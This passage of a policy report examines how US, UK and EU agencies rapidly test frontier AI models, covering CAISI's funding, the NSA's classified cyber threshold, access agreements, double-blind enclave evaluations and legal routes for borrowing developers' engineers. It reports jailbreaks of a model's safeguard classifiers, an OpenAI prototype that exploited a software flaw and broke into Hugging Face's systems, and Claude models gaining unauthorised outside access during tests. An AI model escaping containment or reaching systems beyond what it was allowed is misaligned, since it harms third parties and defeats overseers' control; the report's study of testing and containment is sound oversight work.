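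The larger figure has since returned. By late November the House text included $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. That funding would put CAISI slightly ahead of its British counterpart. Obernolte hoped to pass the bill before Democrats take control of the House on January 3, but Congress has not passed it. Even if the money is approved next year, CAISI would need time to build a staff of experienced testers.

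The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House forced one out in April, days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since, so CAISI gets only part of his attention. Vacancies matter more in a rapid test than in routine work, because somebody has to decide within hours whether to drop other projects and whether to resist a demand for a quick answer.

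CAISI's place in government is also shifting. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

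Then Cairncross lost his job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton is now acting National Cyber Director while the Senate considers Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post. If the October plan still holds, some of the government's civilian testers now answer partly to the head of American intelligence.

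Critics of the staff's informal reporting to the White House, quoted by ABC News, fear that officials there could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. Both could happen. Direct access to the White House would have helped in June, when officials were making decisions by the hour. But the White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, which gives it a reason to prefer mild findings.

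### Britain's single institute

UK AISI is part of a civilian department, but it is not independent, because a minister is responsible for it. If CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of UK AISI's budget, UK AISI has about $80 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, enough to keep separate teams for cyber, biological and safeguard testing and to assign several people to an urgent model without stopping other work.

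The institute gets its secret knowledge from partners. In February 2025 the British government announced that the institute would run a criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. In Britain a civilian institute therefore runs the tests with advice from the intelligence agency, whereas under the American order the intelligence agency makes the key decision and the civilian institute is at most an adviser.

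The British results are good evidence that one well-funded office can work quickly and still publish. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a test leads to a dispute, since nobody has asked UK AISI to justify shutting down a popular product. If the British government had wanted to act as Commerce did in June, it would have needed other departments and would probably have had similar arguments.

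### The NSA as author and judge of the test

In the October Federation of American Scientists memo, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order lets the NSA both help write the test and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. If the agency sets the threshold too low, developers face needless delays, and if it sets it too high, a dangerous model is released without the extra precautions. Developers also cannot check that the agency treats their rivals the same way, which gives them less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

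The order leaves some doubt about how much power the NSA Director has. It says the agencies must "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model, then gives "such a determination" to the Director. On a strict reading, he sets the threshold and some unnamed part of the government applies it. Liu and Hickok both think he makes the final decision on whether each model is covered, which is probably how it works in practice. On either reading, he controls the most important step, though he must consult others, and the Treasury and CISA help build the test.

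Universities routinely write and mark their own tests, and the results are tolerable when a second examiner can mark the same paper. The label also has limited direct effects, since it leads officials to ask for early access to a model and the developer can refuse. A wrong label would delay a company by some weeks or deprive the government of an early look. The objection to one agency writing and marking the test is therefore weaker than it would be under a licensing system, though a label from the NSA might have more influence than the order gives it if Commerce were again considering export controls.

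The NSA's other work is a bigger problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a Financial Times report that the agency uses Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking skills may want early access for its own use, and may prefer that fewer people get the model. Hickok adds that the NSA will also help choose which outside organisations receive the strongest models first. Adding a second examiner would not remove this conflict of interest, which would exist even if the NSA scored the models accurately.

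De Mooy suggests a simpler check, in which officials would publish a rough capability or computing threshold for AI models and keep the detailed tests classified. American export rules for encryption long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. Developers would know in advance whether to expect a review, and outsiders could complain if an obvious candidate escaped one. Publishing a threshold would help hostile hackers much less than publishing a test. However, a crude threshold would go out of date quickly, and someone would need to revise it every few months.

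The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would divide the work another way. According to MeriTalk, Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, and the NSA would review the models. This would partly separate writing the rules from applying them. Reviews would be compulsory and last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. But they would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which are outside the NSA's main expertise, so it would have to borrow specialists, much as CAISI does now.

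### Outside assessors from federally funded research centres

Liu answers the objection by proposing to use federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor and face limits on taking outside business. She names four that already do classified cyber or AI work, including MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. AI companies don't fund them, so they have no commercial reason to please a developer. They also have cleared staff and secure buildings, which addresses one of Gottheimer's complaints about private testing firms. He says those firms lack the capacity and the clearances to replace a government review.

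Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the memo with its costs, sets out the procedure:

1. The agencies write the classified test, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon issues a work order to one of the centres.
3. The developer gives the centre access, and its staff run the test on isolated computers.
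4. The centre reports that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA Director makes the final decision with that record in front of him.

Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which would take about 38 to 58 staff-years of work, including 20 to 30 for the evaluations themselves. Each evaluation would therefore take about one staff-year, or a dozen people working for a month. That would just fit a 30-day window if they all had their clearances and computers ready on the first day. The first year would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million, and later years $20 million to $50 million.

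The proposal would make testing more independent of AI companies than of the NSA, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would sponsor and pay the centres. The NSA's Director would still help write the test and make the decision. But the centres would produce the scores, so he would have to overrule a written record to reach a different decision. This is a real gain, although only a few people would see him do it because everything would be classified. Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated.

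She also considers giving the job to CAISI, but rejects it because CAISI's budget is too small for that many 30-day evaluations and because the order keeps authority with security agencies. The first reason looks doubtful. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between 2024 and May 2026, which is near the rate she has in mind, though some were of models already on the market and NIST does not say how thorough each one was. In its first year, the cheapest version of her plan would cost three times CAISI's annual budget, and the same money would probably buy a good deal of testing at CAISI. The second reason is stronger, because the security agencies won the argument in Washington. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also published by the Federation, would suit the losing side better. It proposes a new research centre under Commerce that could recruit from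 the same pool as the AI companies.

Liu admits that outside assessors would add coordination time, but she gives no estimate in days. The work order, the model handover and the classified report would each take up part of the 30 days. The Pentagon could save some of that time with a standing contract that let a centre start as soon as a model arrived.

When a jailbreak is reported in a model that people are already using, even a few days spent handing over the work would be too long, so the lead agency would have to do the testing itself. Outside assessors would be more useful between emergencies, when they could run the classified test on several models already on sale and compare their scores with the NSA's. Matching scores would give developers some reason to trust the test. If the scores differed, the agencies could fix the test without the pressure of a launch date.

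## Getting access to the model and its safeguards

An agency can test only what the developer provides. American and British testers have no general legal right to see an unreleased model, so they depend on agreements with the companies. If an agreement is vague, testers can lose several days of a short test arguing over missing files and usage limits.

### What testers should ask for

A good request covers six things:

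- A near-final version of the model. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so results from an early version may be out of date by release day.
- A version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A developer can simply switch off a classifier, because it is a separate model. It cannot switch off refusals that the main model learned in training, so it has to supply a different version, usually one that never had that training. Testers should ask which kind they are getting.
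- The safeguards themselves, with the settings that users will face. Testers should also see each classifier's verdict, so that they can tell a blocked request from one the model declined. With Fable 5, they would need to know when the system had passed a request to Opus 4.8.
- Usage limits high enough for repeated runs. A model can respond differently each time, and a tester needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100. Testers also need accounts that the company's misuse monitoring will not suspend.
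- Technical documentation, including the prompt format, the tools the model learned to use, its known faults and the developer's own test results.
- A contact who can fix faults quickly, at weekends if necessary.

Testing a near-final version of the model gives more accurate results but leaves the developer little time to act on them. Testers could use an early version to get their software working and then run the most important tests on the final one.

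### The agreements with American developers

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The 2024 agreements are still in force, but according to NIST, CAISI renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the two agreements "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), which usually record the parties' intentions without being legally binding.

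The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's announcement included no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for refusing. Developers supply versions with reduced safeguards "frequently" rather than always, so a company can presumably decline.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. If an NSA specialist sends a question based on intelligence about a foreign hacking group to a company's ordinary servers, the company may be able to read it. Testers can avoid this by running the model on computers approved for secret material. Installing a large model there and getting it working is slow, and it is best done for one company's systems before an emergency arises.

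Having an agreement does not settle what happens after the test. Anthropic had one throughout the Fable 5 dispute.

### Section 3(b) and the August framework

Section 3(b) of the White House order added a second route for models with strong cyber capabilities. It directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, give officials up to 30 days' early access to one that does, and help choose the trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials may use the model and what they may disclose.

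Officials share the classified threshold only "as appropriate", so developers need to be able to ask whether a model meets it. Companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing would meet it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials would normally need test results to answer, so they probably need some access before they label a model. The order sets access terms only for models that already have the label, though the framework may set terms for earlier access.

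Officials went through the seven-page framework, dated July 31, with companies on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account, quoting people briefed on those meetings. They said a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer does not publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release.

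This definition may be broader than the order's, because national security risks could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber test would not measure.

The White House does not plan to publish the framework. It has also withheld the capability thresholds, testing methods and reporting procedures, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued on September 1 for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and its legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's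 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House withheld all 30 records on its AI framework but had to describe them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already deciding who could receive these models while they were writing the rules. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them, but neither step has public criteria.

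### Which companies take part, and the September accord

The White House had not confirmed any participants when the talks began. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds Google and says all six large companies were taking part. Attending a meeting is weaker evidence of participation than sharing a model, but some companies had already shared theirs. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

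On September 29, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

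The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

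None of these published commitments gives government testers access to a model. The auditors work for the companies, and they check the companies' controls rather than test new models against classified threats. Auditors could still save time in a rapid test if the company let them share what they know, because an auditor who has spent months with its safeguards could explain to testers on the first day how the layers work together.

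The three arrangements cover different sets of companies:

| Company | Announced CAISI testing agreement | Named in reports of the August framework talks | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Not by May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
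| Nvidia | Not by May 2026 | Yes | Yes |

### Compulsory access in the European Union

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, order a developer to provide access to a model for evaluation and require the developer to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

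The 2026 amendment to the Act left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Detailed rules on how the Commission runs its evaluations came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

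Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. According to its August rules, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. An earlier draft of the rules gave a longer list that included model weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

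CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the draft gave the Commission unlimited and "clearly disproportionate" access, and asked for stronger security safeguards. The security point is fair, because each extra copy of the weights gives someone another chance to steal them, and testers can try a jailbreak without the weights. The complaint about unlimited access is weaker, because the draft required each decision to specify the components the Commission wanted and the conditions of access. A developer would not have to hand over everything on the list each time.

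Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They are less useful for rapid testing before launch, because the Act mainly governs models already on the European market and the Commission has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates one. A willing company that already has an agreement can hand over an unreleased model the same day and lend engineers to help run it. The Commission's powers are more useful when a company refuses access to a model that people are already using.

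American developers' consent isn't entirely free either. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Since June, every developer has known that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market in an afternoon. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but they can't tell in advance what would happen if they refused, whereas European developers at least know the maximum fine. Voluntary agreements backed by a limited legal power would probably work better than either system alone, because testers would still get access quickly and could use the legal power if a company refused.

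### What voluntary access leaves out

The largest gap is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The framework excludes these models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Government testers can download and study them without permission, and CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology. But testers get access only once the models are public. If they find something dangerous, no company can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

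This makes testing before release more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in a few hours, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not have switched it off at all. The administration may have worried that a review would slow American open-weight developers while their Chinese rivals carried on. That concern is reasonable, but participation in the framework is voluntary, so the government could have invited the American developers to submit models early.

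Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer, whatever the framework contains. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Officials have considered other measures, such as restricting Americans' dealings with Chinese AI companies through export controls, or letting American firms host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. These measures would limit the use of a model but would not give testers earlier access to it. Closed Chinese models are even harder to test, because American officials could try only the public version, and their questions would pass through the developer's servers.

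The framework could also miss models that a company uses only internally, because its review period counts back from a planned release and these models may not have one. This is a serious omission, because an unreleased model can still do damage. CADE describes how an OpenAI research prototype, which the company never meant to release, exploited an unknown software flaw during testing, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The order lets developers ask about models under development, so OpenAI could have volunteered the prototype, but nothing required it to.

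### Protecting the model and the test questions

Both the developer and the government have secrets to protect in a test. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. If the developer sees the test questions, it could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the next model's scores. Classified questions might also reveal what the government knows about an attacker.

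Confidentiality contracts and promises not to log prompts deal with much of this. The framework's secure storage and access logs make theft of the weights harder and help investigators trace it. But testers also have to contain the model itself, particularly when its safeguards are off. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Government testers could make the same mistake. In autumn 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before a model resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

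A newer method hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, to work on evaluations in which the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) names OpenMined's PySyft software as one of the tools. PySyft can run a test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's processor that hides its contents from whoever operates the machine. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the tester supplies the encrypted questions, and each approves the code that will run. The enclave then gives both sides cryptographic proof that it is running that code.

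OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using only public material: OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and some questions from a public biology dataset. The first test with confidential material came in August 2026, when two outside evaluators, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, ran unpublished prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

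The pilot shows that the method works on a commercial model, though Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller ones. The evaluators used sets of written prompts, which are much simpler to run in an enclave than a hacking test in which the model uses tools for hours. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the cryptographic checks meant to make this safe, but an intelligence agency would probably want to use its own machines.

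For now, testers would do best to prepare a small set of secret questions for an enclave and use ordinary access for everything else. Double-blind tests also make faults harder to fix, because the developer cannot see the prompts or responses and its engineers cannot easily tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a formatting error. When o1 garbled its output in 2024, by contrast, the testers could show OpenAI what had gone wrong.

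## Bringing in the developer's engineers

If a model garbles its output during a short test, the people who helped build it are the most likely to fix the problem quickly. On June 30, 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators in testing future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised dedicated teams for shared government priorities and "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government tests and research. Anthropic did not say how many people or how much computing power it would supply, or who would direct the staff.

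According to Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, the senior technical staff Anthropic had sent to Washington two weeks earlier were Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, who leads the team that evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. Together they could explain the model's capabilities and how its protections worked. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings in Washington the week after they arrived, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

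### Meetings, joint work and secondment

Reports that a company's engineers are "working with" the government can describe very different arrangements. One is a meeting, where engineers answer questions, present their evidence and leave with a list of changes to make. They speak for the company, which pays and instructs them. The press documented this kind of arrangement in June, with names and dates.

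In joint work, the engineers help government testers during the test but remain company employees. Anthropic has promised this arrangement. Some joint work may already have happened in June, since Anthropic says it trained the new classifier while "working closely with the government" and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. But the two sides could have done that by exchanging files and results, and Anthropic did not say who did what.

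A *secondment* is a temporary posting to another organisation. The agency directs the engineer's daily work and applies its own ethics rules, even if the company still pays the salary. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Axios, Quartz and Reuters accounts of the June talks mention a secondment. Carlini, Graham and Orr represented a company that was trying to get a government order lifted, so they were not secondees.

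The difference affects how much people should trust a result. Everyone can discount what a company representative says in a meeting, but readers of a government report may not know that a secondee who helped write it expects to return to the company whose model it covers.

### What the engineers do in a rapid test

The engineers' first job is to get the model running properly on the agency's systems. They can supply the right prompt format and tools, then run a few public tasks and compare the scores with the developer's. If the agency's scores are much lower, the setup is probably at fault, and it is better to find this out on the first morning than after a week of tests.

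The engineers also explain the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets into this margin is much less serious than one that reaches the attacks the classifiers exist to stop. Testers cannot tell where the boundary lies just by seeing whether a request is blocked or answered, but an engineer can show them. However, Anthropic drew that boundary itself and has put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 in its minor category, so testers should use the explanation but also try the technique on harder targets themselves.

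When a run fails, the engineers can look for the cause in server logs that testers may not have. A score of zero can mean that the model lacks the skill, a classifier blocked the response, a tool broke or the time ran out. But the engineers have a conflict of interest, because a company hoping for a quick release benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability and has little reason to look hard for faults that lower it. Testers can guard against this by asking for the company's own scores before the test starts and making the engineers explain any large difference between the two sets of results.

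After a jailbreak report, the developer's engineers can restore the version of the model and the classifier settings that were live at the time. Without that version, a failed attempt to reproduce the attack might only mean that the company has since changed something. The company also has to build the repair, since it has the training data and the systems for retraining its classifiers. Officials should then attack the repaired version without telling the engineers which variations they will try.

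Officials should choose the tests, score them and write the conclusion themselves. A company that helped choose the tests could steer them towards risks it had already dealt with. Scoring often involves judgement as well as counting. Anthropic may well be right that the answers its new classifier lets through are too vague to help an attacker, but officials should read them and decide how much detail is enough, because the company wants the model back on sale.

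American law offers some support for this division. Under the U.S. Code's *Intelligence community public-private talent exchange*, company employees posted to an intelligence agency may do "inherently governmental" work, roughly work that exercises public authority, only if the agency's head requests it in writing. Judging whether a model threatens national security would probably count as such work. Engineers could still point out factual errors in a draft report, provided that officials record any changes.

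### Legal routes for borrowing staff

Engineers who come to meetings need no special legal status, but those who take a post inside an agency usually do. Section 209 of title 18, a criminal statute, bars federal employees from receiving outside pay for their government work, and section 208 bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The routes below handle these rules differently.

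| Route | Who normally pays the engineer | Open to AI companies' staff? | Main limit in a rapid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agreement | The company | Yes | The engineer still answers to the company |
| NIST guest researcher | The home employer | Probably | The engineer has no authority to act for the agency |
| Special government employee | The agency, the company or nobody | Yes | Section 208 still applies |
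| US Tech Force | The agency, while company stock continues to vest | Yes, at partner companies | The engineer must stay out of the company's matters |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, the home employer or both | No | Companies are not eligible |
| Pentagon and intelligence exchanges | The company | Yes | The engineer may not see commercially valuable secrets |
| UK civil service secondment | Often the company, which the department may reimburse | Yes, in principle | The terms depend on each agreement |

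A *cooperative research and development agreement*, the kind CAISI signed with OpenMined, best fits the joint work that Anthropic promised. It lets a federal laboratory and a company pool staff and equipment, though the laboratory may not give the company money. Everyone keeps their own employer, so the engineers' ties to the developer are clear. A guest researcher post at NIST is a similar arrangement for an individual working in its laboratories.

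A *special government employee* is someone whom an agency appoints for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. That is long enough for a rapid test, and the ban on outside pay does not apply. In 1986 the Justice Department dealt with a case in which companies nominated employees for one-year government posts and kept paying them, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026). But an engineer on Anthropic's payroll would have a financial interest in a test of an Anthropic model, so the appointment would remove only one of the two legal obstacles.

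The US Tech Force recruits technologists for the federal government, including company employees who take one or two years of unpaid leave. Its partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), and it was recruiting more than 100 managers from partner companies. Recruits receive a government salary while the stock their company awarded them earlier continues to vest, or become theirs in stages. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the vesting is not in itself illegal outside pay, because the company awarded the stock before the government job was being considered.

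That opinion's assumptions make the Tech Force a poor source of help with a particular model. The Office of Legal Counsel assumed that recruits would work on discrete technology projects, outside policymaking, and stay out of any matter affecting their own company. An OpenAI engineer could therefore help an agency build testing software but could not test an OpenAI model, where the engineer's knowledge would be most useful. The office also assumed that the company was large and publicly traded, with many kinds of customers, and it did not address start-ups. Its conclusion may not apply to a developer that sells little except AI models.

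Even so, agencies also need general skills. Executive Order 14409 gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 60 days to expand the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. CAISI could benefit from such recruits, since its frontier assessment team was not hiring in late September, according to NIST (2026).

Companies cannot lend their engineers to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outsiders join an agency for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* limits eligible employers to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain public-sector associations and non-profits.

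The act could still bring in people who know how to test models but don't work for a developer. Agencies need only a written agreement, and assignments can be part-time or intermittent, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. CAISI could sign an agreement with a university jailbreak researcher now and call on that person whenever a model arrives.

The closest American equivalent of a true secondment is a public-private talent exchange. The Secretary of War can arrange a temporary posting if the company and the employee agree, according to the department's fact sheet *Public-Private Talent Exchange* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, the company keeps paying the employee, who becomes subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. The intelligence agencies have a similar programme. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, describes an amendment that focuses that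 programme on fields including AI and raises the maximum posting from three years to five.

The NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so it appears to have a clear legal way to borrow a developer's engineer. CAISI may not have one. *Trading Places* (2021), a review of exchange programmes by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, lists schemes at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the intelligence director's office and Veterans Affairs, but none at Commerce. Two government-wide schemes were inactive. The Partnership explains that exchanges need a basis in statute, so an agency cannot create its own. If Congress passes the bill that would write CAISI into law, it could add an exchange programme with little extra effort.

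Britain's civil service takes people on secondment from companies under written agreements that cover pay, confidentiality and who directs the work. UK AISI could presumably borrow a developer's engineer this way, but it has less need to. It already has a large technical staff and mainly lacks knowledge of each model, which it can gain through joint work without a secondment.

### Money, rivals' secrets and the return to the company

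Ethics lawyers object to people holding AI stock while they work on AI for the government. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that this would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Michael Fallings, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, asked to whom such an employee would be more loyal. But OPM's director, Kupor (2026), argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone worth recruiting from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable.

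Both sides have a point, but the lawyers' worry is stronger in AI testing than in most government work. Recruits' stock vests only while they remain employed by the company, so they have a reason not to annoy the people they will return to. The usual remedy is recusal, or staying out of the employer's affairs, which works well in a department that deals with thousands of suppliers. But only a few companies build frontier models, and a harsh result for one may help the others, so an engineer from one developer is not neutral about its rivals either.

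Fortune (2026) reports that Kupor has promised safeguards such as keeping recruits out of procurement decisions, but that would not stop a recruit from influencing a test score. It would be safer to have company engineers work openly as company representatives, only on their own company's model, and to fill agency posts with people who have sold their shares.

Visiting engineers could also see rivals' secrets, because CAISI handles unreleased models from several companies. The laws behind both talent exchanges bar company staff from seeing trade secrets and other commercially valuable information, so during a jailbreak test officials would have to run the comparisons with other developers' unreleased models themselves. They should also give visiting engineers accounts that reach only their own company's model, and keep other results on separate machines. Otherwise, other companies might share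 less next time.

The engineers will eventually go back to work on the developer's next model, and they cannot forget the test questions they have seen. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act programme is designed for people to return to their old jobs, which its agreements protect. The best way to protect secret questions is to keep them from the developer's engineers. If a fault appears only on a secret question, officials can write a harmless question in the same format and ask the engineers to use it to fix the fault.

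### Clearance and nationality

A company engineer can't join a classified test without a security clearance, which requires US citizenship and a sponsoring agency, according to RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*. Background checks may not finish during a test that lasts a few days, so the agency should sponsor a few engineers at each major developer beforehand. These engineers could work with the classified test questions and give colleagues without clearances unclassified descriptions of any faults.

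Citizenship caused a more immediate problem in June. Lutnick's order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it forbade them to use the model without a licence while the government wanted the company to repair a safeguard. Anthropic has not said how much this slowed the repair.

The restriction probably did little for security, because some of these people had presumably worked on the models and already knew a lot about them. If the department uses such controls again, it could exempt a named list of repair staff from the start and ask the company to log their access. Officials could leave any employee they suspected off the list.

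### The removal of Collin Burns

Recruiting from developers also carries political risk. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, and replaced him within days. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction and had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

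Commerce gave no reason for the change, so its account does not contradict the Post's. The timing also fits the Post's account, since Anthropic was then in open conflict with the Pentagon. If the Post is right, ethics rules would not have protected Burns, because selling shares or staying out of Anthropic's affairs can remove a financial interest but can't change where someone used to work.

Burns would have understood Anthropic's models better than most officials when the Fable 5 dispute began two months later. But he might have had to recuse himself, and officials who already distrusted the company would have doubted any finding in its favour. So even without the White House's objection, his expertise might have been hard to use in the case where it mattered most.

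Politics affected outside experts too. During the dispute, Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Engineers considering a government posting will notice this, and the best of them can stay in well-paid jobs instead. Agencies could make postings less risky by borrowing engineers from several developers at once, letting career officials choose them, and guaranteeing in writing that a dispute with their company won't end a posting early.

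## Measuring dangerous capabilities in days or weeks

Testers rarely have time to design a capability test after a new model arrives, so they mostly run tasks the agency prepared months earlier and compare the scores with those of other models.

### How testers build a short test

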